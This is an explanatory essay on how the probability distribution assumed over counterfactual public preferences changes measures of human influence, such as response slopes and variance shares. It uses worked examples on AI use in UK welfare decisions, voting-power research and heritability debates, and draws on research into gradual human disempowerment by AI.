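# Choosing the probability distribution over counterfactual preferences in measures of human influence

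## Why measuring human influence requires a distribution over preferences

A measure of human influence quantifies how strongly an outcome, such as a law, a budget, or the share of an agency's decisions in which software takes part, depends on what people want. Political scientists build such measures to study whether governments respond to voters, and voting theorists build them to compare the power of committee members. AI researchers now want them too, because AI systems take part in decisions that only people used to make. Influence concerns what would happen if people wanted something different, so anyone who computes an average measure of it has to decide which other preferences to consider and how much weight to give each. A counterfactual preference is one that people do not now hold, but that an analyst supposes they hold in order to ask what the outcome would then be. A preference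 distribution is the set of probabilities that the analyst assigns to the preferences over which influence is averaged.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, is testing a machine learning model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). The department says its staff will always make the decision on a selected claim. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran in late 2024, found that 59% were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, up from 44% in 2022/23. Only 18% had heard of this use of AI. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people in the UK who should decide Universal Credit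 claims, on a scale from 0 for "definitely a public servant" to 100 for "definitely the AI program". With the AI exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the average answer was 45.4, slightly in favor of the public servant.

Suppose the British public wanted a different level of AI use in these decisions, much lower or much higher. Would it get it?

We can't tell from those figures whether the public influences the department. The department still went ahead with a trial when concern rose, but it might have gone further if concern had stayed at 44%. Its promise to leave decisions with staff could be a response to public unease, or to legal caution unrelated to public opinion. To distinguish these, we would need to know what the department would do if the public's preferences were different.

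### Agreement without influence

Even if the department had done exactly what the public wanted, that would not show that the public had influenced it. Political scientists use the term "congruence" for a match between opinion and policy. In *Measuring Political Inequality*, Bartels (2023) distinguishes congruence from influence, which he defines as the causal impact of citizens' preferences on politicians' choices. He takes this causal interpretation from Nagel's 1975 book *The Descriptive Analysis of Power*, which treats power as a positive causal relationship between what an actor prefers and what happens.

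Policy can be congruent with citizens' preferences without being influenced by them. Policymakers may have wanted the same thing as citizens, or a common cause may move both. For example, a foreign threat can raise both defence spending and public support for it, even if ministers rely only on their own strategic judgement. Policy can also shape preferences, since people who grow up with a generous welfare state may come to favour one. Bartels notes that studies in several countries find large inequalities of influence between citizens alongside more modest inequalities of congruence, a situation that some call "democracy by coincidence".

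Chance also produces a good deal of agreement. Matsusaka (2024), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, compared 4,192 votes by US state legislators on 33 laws with the results of later referendums on the same laws in the legislators' own districts. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time, while coin flips would have matched it 50% of the time. Matsusaka's earlier work on 500 state-issue pairs found that policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time, against the same 50% benchmark. Even the margin above chance may not reflect influence, because legislators who share their district's outlook would produce it without consulting voters.

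### Why researchers on AI want a measure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that human influence over the economy, culture and the state could erode step by step, without any AI system seizing power. They say these systems now broadly deliver what people want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought to run. With or without elections, a government has some reason to keep its population content if it depends on workers' taxes and on officials and soldiers who might refuse orders. That reason weakens if AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as an existing example, because these states get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. They expect losses of influence in one system to spread to the others,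 as when companies use growing economic power to shape regulation and public opinion. They think humans could eventually lose influence permanently, to a degree that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The early stages might look like success. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, where citizens still vote but the important decisions no longer depend on them. An analyst who checked only whether outcomes matched citizens' wishes could find nothing wrong.

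Kulveit and colleagues therefore ask for ways to "detect and quantify" the process, and suggest indicators such as the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes. The first two measure how much AI does, not how little people's wishes matter. An agency that hands every claim to software could follow the public's wishes more closely than an agency that uses no software. Only the indicator about democratic mechanisms concerns influence directly, and they give no formula for it. They also list how to distinguish AI that augments human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence as an open research question.

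Their case rests on incentives and historical analogy. It does not measure a decline in human influence, so a reader who doubts that one is under way would need an index to check. Later work only partly fills this gap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within the narrower field of military AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants at scale, but focuses on the disempowerment of individuals because that is tractable to investigate. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes making a metric of human power the objective of an AI system, so a flaw in the metric could make the system behave badly.

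### The outcome as a function of preferences

Let X be the percentage of benefit decisions in which the public wants AI to take part, and Y the percentage in which it does. Let Z stand for everything else that bears on the result: the AI systems' own tendencies, competition between suppliers or between governments, the law. Then

Y = f(X, Z)

The function f is a causal claim. It gives the outcome for every combination of X and Z, including combinations that have never occurred.

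Z contains only what would stay the same if the public's preference were different. If a shift in opinion would lead Parliament to change the law, that change belongs in f, because it is part of how the public gets its way. An analyst who held the law fixed would miss the influence being measured. For brevity, the formulas below represent the public's preference as a single number, which is a simplification. Dong and colleagues found that UK benefit claimants were more averse to AI than non-claimants, by 5.7 points on average across twenty combinations of speed and accuracy, so the choice of whose preference counts as X matters.

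The function f shows that agreement and influence can each occur without the other. Suppose f(X, Z) = 60 whatever the public wants. If the public happens to want 60, it gets exactly what it wants but has no influence. Suppose instead that f(X, Z) = X + 20, for any X up to 80. The public never gets the level it wants, but any change in that level changes the outcome by the same amount.

### Three ways to put a number on influence

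An influence index is any number that summarises how strongly outcomes depend on preferences. The simplest takes a single counterfactual preference. If the public now wants x₀, and the analyst supposes that it wants x₁ while the other factors stay at z, the response ratio is the change delivered divided by the change wanted:

[f(x₁, z) − f(x₀, z)] / (x₁ − x₀)

If the public's preferred level fell from 40 to 20 and actual AI use fell from 60 to 55, the ratio would be 5/20, or 0.25. "Change wanted" here means the shift in the preference itself, which can differ from the gap between preference and outcome. In an example from Matsusaka, the minimum wage is $11, and citizens who wanted $10 come to want $11. A government that then raises the wage to $12 has a response ratio of 1. A government that does nothing has a ratio of 0, even though citizens now have exactly the wage they want. Matsusaka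 concludes that responsiveness is an unreliable guide to representation, and he is right about representation in his sense, but the ratio is still useful for judging whether the outcome depends on the public.

The response slope replaces the single comparison with an average over many preferences:

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

This is the slope of the straight line that best fits outcomes to preferences, or the average change in outcome per unit change in preference. Political scientists call it responsiveness and estimate it by regression. Across all the votes in Matsusaka's data it was 1.08, meaning that one more percentage point of public support for a law was associated with a 1.08-point higher chance that the legislator voted for it.

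The variance share asks how much of the variation in outcomes comes from preferences alone. Its derivation starts by splitting the outcome's distance from its overall mean into two parts:

Y − E[Y] = (Y − E[Y|X]) + (E[Y|X] − E[Y])

Here E[Y|X] is the average outcome when the preference is X. Now square both sides and take the average. At any given X the first bracket averages to zero and the second is a constant, so the cross term vanishes, which leaves the law of total variance:

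Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

The first term on the right is the variation that remains once the preference is known. The second is the variation in the average outcome as the preference changes. Dividing the second by the total gives the variance share:

Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

It runs from 0 to 1, and statisticians call it the first-order Sobol index. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) defines it from the same decomposition. The total Sobol index, 1 − Var(E[Y|Z])/Var(Y), is the share of variance that would remain if one knew everything except X, so it also includes effects that preferences have only in combination with other factors.

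The slope and the variance share can differ greatly. If Y = 0.1X and nothing else varies, preferences explain all the variance, but the slope is 0.1, so the public gets only a tenth of any change it asks for. If Y = 100 − X, the variance share is again 1, but the slope is −1, so the outcome moves against the public every time, which is hardly power in Nagel's sense.

Both indices describe causal influence only if X varies independently of Z. The analyst can stipulate this in a thought experiment, because supposing a different preference means changing only that preference. In real data, X and Z may not be independent, and the common causes that Bartels describes will then distort the estimates.

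### Why the function is not enough

An analyst who knew f perfectly and knew how Z varies could calculate the average outcome for each possible preference and plot it as a curve. She still couldn't calculate the response slope or the variance share, because Cov(X, Y), Var(X) and Var(E[Y|X]) are all averages over X, and calculating them requires a probability distribution over preferences.

Suppose the department will use as much AI as people want until it reaches half of all decisions, and then stops, so that the curve follows the public exactly up to 50 and is flat above it. If the distribution's support (the set of preferences to which it gives any probability) lies wholly below 50, the response slope is 1. If the support lies wholly above 50, the slope and the variance share are both 0, even though the department and the law are the same in both calculations. In the special case of a perfectly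 straight curve, the slope is the same under every distribution with any spread, but the variance share still changes with the spread of X. The response ratio doesn't average over preferences, but the analyst still has to pick x₁, and on the curve that flattens at 50, that choice determines the result in the same way.

Publishing the whole curve instead of an index is a good option when the curve is known. But comparing years or countries usually requires a single figure, and even plotting the curve requires choosing where it starts and ends.

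Sensitivity analysis studies how a model's inputs drive its output. Hart and Gremaud describe it as three steps: define a probability distribution for the inputs, evaluate f at samples from it, and compute statistics from the results. They observe that much of the research has concentrated on the sampling and the statistics and has left the distribution to the user. However, they cite earlier work in which changing the input distributions altered the ranking of the inputs by importance. In the welfare case, public preference might rank above commercial competition under one distribution and below it under another.

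A preference distribution for measuring influence has to cover what the public might have wanted instead of what it wants now. Pollsters can find out roughly what the public wants now, but more polling will not settle how much those alternatives should differ from current opinion. An engineer's distribution over a beam's stiffness is different, because the beam has an actual stiffness and the probabilities express uncertainty about it, which better tests could reduce.

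There are four main candidates. A historical distribution bases its probabilities on how opinion in the same society has varied over time, so a rise in concern like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute recorded would help set its width. A cross-national distribution uses differences between countries, on the reasoning that the public in one country could come to want what the public in another wants today. A uniform distribution gives equal weight to every preference in a stated range or list, however unlikely anyone is to hold it. Worst-case analysis instead finds the preference, or the distribution within a stated set, that makes measured influence lowest.

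## How the choice of distribution changes the measured influence

Consider a department that gives the public every change it asks for. Put the public's preference X and the outcome Y on one scale, where 0 is the present level of AI use in benefit decisions, 1 is the largest increase that anyone proposes and −1 is the largest cut. Let

Y = X + Z

Suppose the other factors, Z, vary independently of X with a variance of 0.01, so they typically raise or lower the outcome by about 0.1.

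Because X and Z are independent, Cov(X, Z) = 0, and so Cov(X, Y) = Var(X). Dividing by Var(X) gives a response slope of 1 under every distribution with any spread. The variance share behaves differently. The average outcome at a given preference is X + E[Z], and E[Z] is a constant, so the variance of that average is Var(X). The variances of independent quantities add, which makes Var(Y) equal to Var(X) + 0.01. Therefore

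Variance share = Var(X) / (Var(X) + 0.01)

| Var(X) | Standard deviation of X | Response slope | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.8 |

The department behaves identically in every row. The share rises from 0.2 to 0.8 only because the analyst has assumed that opinion varies more.

This could cause a false alarm about disempowerment. If opinion about AI in the welfare system became more stable over a decade, and Var(X) fell from 0.04 to 0.0025, the variance share would drop from 0.8 to 0.2 even though the department still did everything the public asked.

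A real loss of influence could also leave the variance share unchanged. If the department delivers only a fraction b of each change in public opinion, the slope is b and the variance share is b²Var(X) / (b²Var(X) + 0.01). If b falls from 1 to 0.5 while the standard deviation of opinion doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, b²Var(X) stays at 0.01 and the share stays at 0.5, even though the department now delivers half as much for the same change in opinion.

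### Achen's warning about correlations

Political scientists ran into this problem in the 1970s. In 1963 Miller and Stokes had published the first large study to collect the political positions of both US legislators and their constituents, and their analysis relied on correlations between the two. In a linear model like the one above, the square of the correlation between X and Y (often written R²) equals the variance share, so it has the same defect.

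In *Measuring Representation* (1977), Christopher Achen criticised the use of correlations. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, describes two scatter plots from Achen's article. The points lie equally close to the regression line in both, but R² is 0.5 in the plot where X varies more and 0.2 in the other. These are the values in the first two rows of the table. With the same slope and scatter, raising R² from 0.2 to 0.5 takes a fourfold increase in Var(X).

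In a numerical example from King, three observations have X values of 2, 4 and 4 and outcomes of 5, 5 and 6, which gives a slope of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.50. He then adds a fourth observation that falls exactly on the existing line, with an X value of 20 and an outcome of 9.5. The slope stays at 0.25, but the correlation rises to 0.98 and R² rises from 0.25 to 0.96. An analyst could inflate a measure of human influence in the same way, by adding one radical preference to a list of moderate ones.

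King recommends reporting the slope in its original units. That solves the problem in the linear case, but it requires X and Y to have comparable units. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, show that doubling every number on the scale used for voters' preferences halves the estimated slope, though no legislator has changed behaviour. They argue that when the relation between the two scales is unknown, the only meaningful hypothesis to test is that the slope is zero. The survey answers that Dong and colleagues collected aren't percentages of decisions, so a slope of 0.5 between them and the percentage of decisions that use AI wouldn't mean that the public gets half of what it wants. The variance share avoids this problem, since doubling every value of X leaves it unchanged.

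Achen thought the main difficulty was conceptual, because researchers rarely connected their measures to democratic ideas such as the equality of citizens. More than forty years later, Bartels makes much the same complaint about research on political inequality. The variance share is a sensible measure of how much of the variation in outcomes over some period came from variation in what people wanted. Reading it as a description of the institution is a mistake, because it also depends on how much people changed their minds.

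### Lewontin's argument about causes

Geneticists had a parallel dispute about heritability, the share of the variation in a trait across a population that comes from genetic differences. Here genes take the place of X and the environment takes the place of Z. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) objected to the inference that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. He pointed out that a trait with a heritability of 1 can still respond to a simple change in the environment, as when an inborn error of metabolism is treated.

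The same inference would be wrong about AI. Suppose the choices of AI developers explain all the variance in some outcome over twenty years, and public opinion explains none. The public might still be able to change the outcome if it came to want something it hadn't wanted in those years.

Lewontin described the analysis of variance as "local", meaning that its results depend on which genotypes and environments occur in the population under study. If genes account for little of the variance, they may have little effect on the trait, or the members of the population may have nearly the same genes, and the analysis can't show which. Similarly, b²Var(X) could be low because the department is unresponsive or because the public seldom changes its mind.

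A larger sample of the same population wouldn't help, because the genotypes that exist today are not representative of all possible genotypes. Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the "norm of reaction", a table that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. In the measurement of influence, the function f corresponds to this table.

He allowed one exception, for cases where genetic and environmental effects add together, so that two genotypes differ by the same amount in every environment. He held that the analysis can then recover the functional relationship and that the distributions become irrelevant. He was right about the sizes of the effects, but the distributions still change each effect's share of the variance. In Y = X + Z, the effects of X and Z add together, and X's share still ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

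Later writers disagreed with Lewontin's examples more than with his conclusion. Northcott extends the critique and argues that analysis of variance is a poor tool for measuring the strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples conflate the effects of genotypes and locations with the measurable factors behind those effects. This objection matters less for human influence, where X is already a stated preference and nobody has to discover which hidden factor it represents.

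### Two rules, worked in full

In the linear case the slope gives the right answer under any distribution. It loses this advantage once the response is curved, as an invented example shows. Let

Y = g(X) + Z

with X between −1 and 1, and Var(Z) again 0.01. The function g describes how the department responds to the public, which currently wants 0.

Under Rule A, the department follows the public's wishes but changes by at most 0.2 in either direction. If the public wants an increase of 0.1, it gets 0.1, and if it wants 0.7, it gets 0.2. A legal limit or a long contract with a supplier could have this effect. Under Rule B, the department ignores wishes for a change of 0.2 or less and fully follows larger ones. The public gets nothing if it wants an increase of 0.1 but gets the full amount if it wants 0.7. A department that reconsidered its policy only after a large shift in opinion would behave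 this way.

Suppose that opinion in this society has varied by up to 0.2 around its present level, and that the publics of other countries want levels up to 0.5 above or below the present one. If, for simplicity, each distribution is flat across its range, the historical distribution covers ±0.2, the cross-national distribution ±0.5 and the uniform distribution the full ±1. Real applications often start from equally rough assumptions. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, note that analysts often put a symmetric distribution around their best estimate and choose its variance with limited knowledge.

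Take Rule A over the full range. A fifth of all preferences lie within ±0.2, where the department delivers exactly what the public wants, and the average of g(X)² there is 0.2²/3, or 0.0133. The other four-fifths lie beyond the limit, where g(X)² is always 0.04. Since g(X) averages zero, its variance is

0.2 × 0.0133 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.0347

Adding Var(Z) gives a total variance of 0.0447, so the variance share is 0.0347/0.0447, or 0.78.

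For the slope, Cov(X, Y) is the average of X times g(X). Beyond the limit, preferences are on average 0.6 from zero and the department delivers 0.2, so

Cov(X, Y) = 0.2 × 0.0133 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0987

Var(X) over the full range is 1/3, so the slope is 0.30. Repeating the calculation for the other cases gives this table:

| Measure | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance share, historical (±0.2) | 0.57 | 0 |
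| Response slope, historical (±0.2) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Variance share, cross-national (±0.5) | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Response slope, cross-national (±0.5) | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Variance share, uniform (±1) | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Response slope, uniform (±1) | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Lowest response ratio, starting from 0 (±1) | 0.2 | 0 |

### Which rule gives people more influence?

On both indices, Rule A ranks far above Rule B under the historical distribution but below it under the cross-national and uniform distributions. Rule A ranks above Rule B again in the worst case, because the public gets at least a fifth of any change it might want under Rule A but can get none of it under Rule B.

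It doesn't take a large disagreement about the distribution to reverse the ranking. For a flat distribution over ±a, where a is at least 0.2, the slopes are

Rule A: 0.3/a − 0.004/a³

Rule B: 1 − 0.008/a³

Rules A and B have equal slopes when a is about 0.34 and equal variance shares when a is about 0.31. Between those values, the two indices rank the rules in opposite orders. At ±0.32, for example, Rule A has the higher slope (0.82 against 0.76), but Rule B has the higher variance share (0.72 against 0.70).

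Each rule can also look nearly perfect, depending on the distribution. Rule A has a slope of 1.00 under the historical distribution, which hides the limit at 0.2. Rule B has a slope of 0.99 under the uniform distribution, although the department ignores every preference this society has held. Lewontin described a biological counterpart of Rule B, called canalisation, in which a trait hardly varies across the environments a species has usually lived in but becomes sensitive to the environment outside that range. He concluded that geneticists need to know more than how the trait has varied within the historical range.

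Rule B's slope is so high partly because the slope gives large demands more weight than small ones, even under a uniform distribution. When preferences are centred on zero, as they are here, the slope is an average of the response ratios, weighted by the square of each preference. Rule B ignores a fifth of the preferences in ±1, but this lowers its slope by only 0.008. If every preference counted equally, the average response ratio over the full range would be 0.80 for Rule B and 0.52 for Rule A.

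As the range of preferences widens from ±0.2 to ±1, Rule A's slope falls from 1.00 to 0.30, but its variance share rises from 0.57 to 0.78. Both changes come from the department's ±0.2 limit. More preferences lie beyond the limit, so the department delivers a smaller part of what the public asks for, and the slope falls. The outcome is also at one limit or the other more often, which increases the variance that comes from preferences. Z varies as much as before, so preferences account for a larger share of the total. The share measures how far the public determines where the outcome falls within the range the department allows. A narrow allowed range does not reduce the share unless it is so narrow that most of the variance comes from Z.

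The slope is therefore the better index for an analyst who worries that AI systems or their developers will confine the public to a narrow set of options. An analyst who used only the share would think that Rule A gave the public more influence when the public wanted more radical things, which is when the limit binds.

The worst case also depends on the chosen range of preferences and the starting preference. Over a range of ±0.5, Rule A's lowest ratio would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the public already wanted an increase of 0.3, Rule A's ratio for any larger increase would be zero, because the department would already have reached its limit.

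### When the other drivers of the outcome change

The variance share also depends on the distribution of Z. If Var(Z) rises from 0.01 to 0.04, perhaps because competition between AI suppliers becomes more erratic, Rule A's variance share under the uniform distribution falls from 0.78 to 0.46. The department still responds to every preference exactly as it did before, and Rule A's slope and lowest response ratio remain 0.30 and 0.2.

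When Var(Z) rises, the public can rely less on getting what it wants. Suppose Z follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the public wants an increase of 0.2. Under Rule A, the chance that AI use rises at all is about 98% when Var(Z) is 0.01 and about 84% when it is 0.04. If influence means reliable control, that is a reason to say the public has lost some. But the public's change of mind still moves the outcome by the same amount, so if influence means the difference that preferences make, nothing has changed. A fall in the variance share doesn't show whether the public's control has become less reliable or its preferences make less difference, so anyone who reports it should also report Var(X), Var(Z) and the slope.

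A rise in the share can mislead in the same way. If one dominant supplier with steady commercial aims replaced several erratic ones, Var(Z) might fall to 0.0025, and Rule A's share would rise to 0.93. In the extreme case, the supplier pushes AI use up by 0.5 whatever the public wants. Z is then constant, so preferences explain all the variance in the outcome and the share is 1. The push doesn't affect the slope, so only a measure of congruence would detect it.

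So far X and Z have simply added together, so changes in Z have left the slope alone. Lewontin's more general point was that causes often interact, and then the apparent effect of each depends on the distribution of the other. Suppose the department does exactly what the public wants when it is free to choose, but a supplier's contract sometimes holds AI use at 0. Let Z be 1 when the department is free, with probability p, and 0 when the contract binds, so that

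Y = X × Z

With preferences centred on zero, the slope and the variance share both equal p, so both are 0.1 if the contract binds nine times in ten. The total Sobol index, which also counts interactions, is 1 for any p above zero, because the outcome would never vary if X were fixed at zero. In this example, an analyst who reported only the total index would credit the public with full influence over a decision it affects one time in ten.

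### Selecting the cases to study

Researchers who study real governments often set the distribution through their choice of cases. The political scientist Martin Gilens concluded in 2005 that US government policy was virtually unrelated to what low- and middle-income citizens wanted. Researchers in this field have often restricted their data to issues on which income groups disagree, because those issues seem to show whose wishes count. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this restriction produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole dataset weakens or reverses in parts of it, and misled researchers about whose preferences policy reflects.

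A hypothetical example shows how such a restriction can distort the results. Suppose policy is a weighted average of support among poorer citizens, with a weight of 0.4, and richer citizens, with a weight of 0.6. The groups disagree on two issues. On the first, 30% of poorer and 70% of richer citizens are in favour, so policy is 54. On the second, the percentages are reversed, so policy is 46. Between these two issues, support among poorer citizens rises by 40 points while policy falls by 8, a slope of −0.2. Adding two issues on which the groups agree, one with 20% support in both groups and one with 80%, gives policies of 20 and 80 and changes the slope for poorer citizens to 0.63. Neither slope matches their true weight of 0.4, but a regression that includes both groups recovers both weights from the four issues.

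Bartels makes a similar recommendation. He sees no reason to think that limiting the data to disagreements corrects the bias from analysing each group separately. He regards Gilens's use of the restriction as relatively benign, because Gilens also ran regressions on all 1,779 policy questions that included every income group's preferences, and these also suggested unequal influence. If Bartels is right, the restriction is a bigger problem for studies that relied on it alone than for Gilens's main finding.

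Restricting the cases also makes estimates less precise. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien analysed only the 185 questions on which majorities of affluent and middle-income people disagreed. They concluded that the two groups won almost equally often, and found this encouraging. Bartels replies that the restriction made the standard errors of the key estimates four or five times as large, and that results this imprecise are uninformative about whether the groups have equal influence.

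## Drawing preferences from historical variation

If public support for AI in benefit decisions has usually stayed within five points of its average, a distribution based on that history assigns most of its probability to preferences within five points of today's and almost none to a demand for a complete ban.

The main advantage of drawing preferences from historical variation is that the analyst makes a factual claim about how much opinion varies, which surveys can prove wrong. Changes of this size are also hard to dismiss as fanciful, because people have gone through them. The analyst can also look up what governments did after those changes instead of predicting it.

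*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in US public opinion with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. The changes were often in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and concerned a salient issue, and opinion seemed to affect policy more than the reverse. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2017) found that the liberalism of a US state's public predicted later changes in that state's policy between 1936 and 2014. Predicting later changes is better evidence of influence than agreement at a single moment, but a common cause could still produce this pattern if it affected the public before it affected politicians.

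### Testing the coin-flip model of voting

Research on voting power shows that checking a distribution against data can matter a great deal. Voting theorists often define a voter's power as the chance that her vote decides the election. That chance depends on how everyone else votes, so calculating it requires a probability distribution over other people's preferences. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure, assumes that every voter is equally likely to choose either of two parties, independently of everyone else. Its defenders know that people don't vote like this, but want a measure that reflects only the voting rules.

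Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared this assumption with election results. Let v be the share of n votes that goes to the first party, and p(0.5) the probability density of v at one half. A single vote matters only if the others are almost exactly tied, and for large n

Chance of being decisive ≈ p(0.5) / n

Under coin flips, v is approximately normal, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The height of a normal curve at its centre is 1/(standard deviation × √(2π)), so p(0.5) is √(2/π) × √n, and

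Chance of being decisive ≈ √(2/π) / √n ≈ 0.8/√n

Now suppose that the spread of v is the same in large and small electorates. Then p(0.5) is a constant, and the chance of being decisive is proportional to 1/n. With a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, p(0.5) is about 8, and the two assumptions give these results:

| Number of voters | Coin flips | Normal around 0.5, standard deviation 0.05 |
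|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.000008 |

For a million voters, the two estimates of a voter's chance of deciding the result differ by a factor of 100. The choice of distribution also changes the comparison between large and small electorates. In US presidential elections, almost all states give all their electoral votes to the state's winner. Suppose one state has 100 times as many voters and electoral votes as another, which makes it roughly 100 times as likely to decide the national result. Under coin flips, a voter in the large state is a tenth as likely as a voter in the small state to decide her state's result, so she has ten times as much power overall. If the spread of vote shares is the same in both states, she is a hundredth as likely to decide her state's result, and the two voters have equal power.

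Theorists who used the coin-flip model concluded that the presidential system favoured voters in large states. Some also recommended giving countries votes in international bodies in proportion to the square root of their populations.

The coin-flip model implies that elections get closer as electorates grow, with the typical margin (as a proportion of the vote) shrinking in proportion to n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters. Gelman and colleagues fitted a curve with a free exponent to the margins in every state, excluding the District of Columbia, in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.03 (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002, *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*), which puts −0.5 far outside the plausible range. Large states had slightly closer elections than small ones, but the difference was much smaller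 than the coin-flip model implies.

Gelman and colleagues repeated the analysis for US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe. In every case the exponent was nearer to 0 than to −0.5. They also used earlier forecasts of presidential elections between 1952 and 1992, which accounted for each state's political leaning, to estimate a voter's chance of casting a decisive vote. That chance hardly varied with state size, except that it was slightly higher in the very smallest states, because every state gets at least three electoral votes.

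A further test showed that the coin-flip model fails because it leaves out events that change many people's minds together. For each election, the researchers shifted the results in all 435 congressional districts by the same amount, so that the national vote was tied, and then reassigned the districts to states at random. This removed the national, regional and state swings that move many voters in the same direction. In the reshuffled data, the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-flip model implies.

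Analysts who measure human influence over AI could easily make the same mistake. If a hundred million citizens each chose a preference by an independent coin toss, the national percentage would have a standard deviation of 0.005 percentage points. Public opinion would be practically constant, and the variance share would be close to zero for almost any institution. Treating citizens as equals doesn't require this assumption, as Gelman and colleagues point out, because a model can treat all voters alike and still allow their votes to be correlated.

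The 2002 article also shows how to build a distribution from past variation. Starting from the results of the 2000 presidential election, Gelman and colleagues simulated 500 alternatives by adding random shifts with standard deviations of 6 percentage points for the nation, 2 for each region, 4 for each state and 9 for each district. They estimated these standard deviations from changes in results between elections, and adjusting them moderately had little effect on the pattern of voting power.

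Past data can give a probability for something that has never happened. Gelman and colleagues note that none of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House over a century ended in a tie, but about 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. If those margins were evenly spread between a 1,000-vote defeat and a 1,000-vote victory, about one election in 80,000 would be tied. The estimate is reasonable because margins close to a tie have occurred on both sides. The same reasoning does not extend to a preference far outside the range of past opinion, because there are no such data around it.

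### Building a distribution for opinion about AI

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives results from six surveys that asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or equally concerned and excited.

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
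| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

The analyst first has to decide whether this series is suitable. For a large database of US opinion, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner (2021), in *The Composition of the Opinion Series*, accepted only questions about policy preferences that pollsters had asked in identical form in more than one year. Pew's question is about a feeling, and someone can be concerned about AI without wanting the government to use less of it. An analyst who uses the series is therefore treating concern as a stand-in for wanting less AI. The 2021 survey also worded the question differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do. The large rise from 38% to 52% came later, between two surveys that used the same wording and were both conducted entirely online, so neither the wording nor the survey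 method explains it.

The standard deviation depends heavily on the time window. It is 7.1 points over all six surveys but only 1.0 over the four since 2023. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, required at least ten years of data for a usable series, and Pew's covers less than five.

The analyst can use either past levels of opinion or the changes from one survey to the next, which indicate how far opinion might move by the next survey. The five changes in Pew's series are +1, +14, −1, −1 and +2, with a standard deviation of 6.3. The gaps between surveys range from under eight months to more than a year, so treating these as annual changes would be a rough approximation.

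A straight line fitted to the levels by date rises 3.4 points a year, and the levels have a standard deviation of 4.8 points around it.

Some of the remaining variation is sampling error. Pew's margin of error in 2026 was ±1.8 points at 95% confidence, which implies a standard error of 1.8/1.96 = 0.92 points and a variance of 0.84. If the other surveys were equally precise, the analyst should subtract 0.84 from the variance of the levels and about twice that from the variance of the changes, since each change contains the errors of two surveys.

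To see how these choices affect an influence index, suppose a score for how strictly the government regulates AI rises by one point for each point of public concern, X. Other factors, independent of X, also move the score, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The response slope is then 1 in every row of the following table, and the variance share is Var(X)/(Var(X) + 25).

| Distribution based on | Standard deviation after removing sampling error | Variance share |
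|---|---|---|
| Levels, all six surveys | 7.1 | 0.67 |
| Changes between surveys | 6.1 | 0.60 |
| Levels, trend removed | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| Levels since 2023 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

All the rows come from the same survey question, and an analyst could defend any of them. Readers can check each step because the distribution is empirical, but the analyst still has to choose the window and decide how to handle the trend. An analyst who reports a variance share based on a historical distribution should therefore show how the share changes under other reasonable choices.

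### What a change in a survey series means

To help interpret trends, Coggins and colleagues distinguish absolute change, in which people come to want something different, from relative change, in which policy changes but what people want does not. They illustrate relative change with a public whose views stay fixed on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower numbers mean more government. A third of the public wants policy at 30 or below, a third between 30 and 70, and a third at 70 or above. When a party that sets policy at 30 is in power, only the first group says the government should do more, so a survey finds 33% in favour. When a party that sets policy at 70 takes over, the middle group also says so, and the figure rises to 67%.

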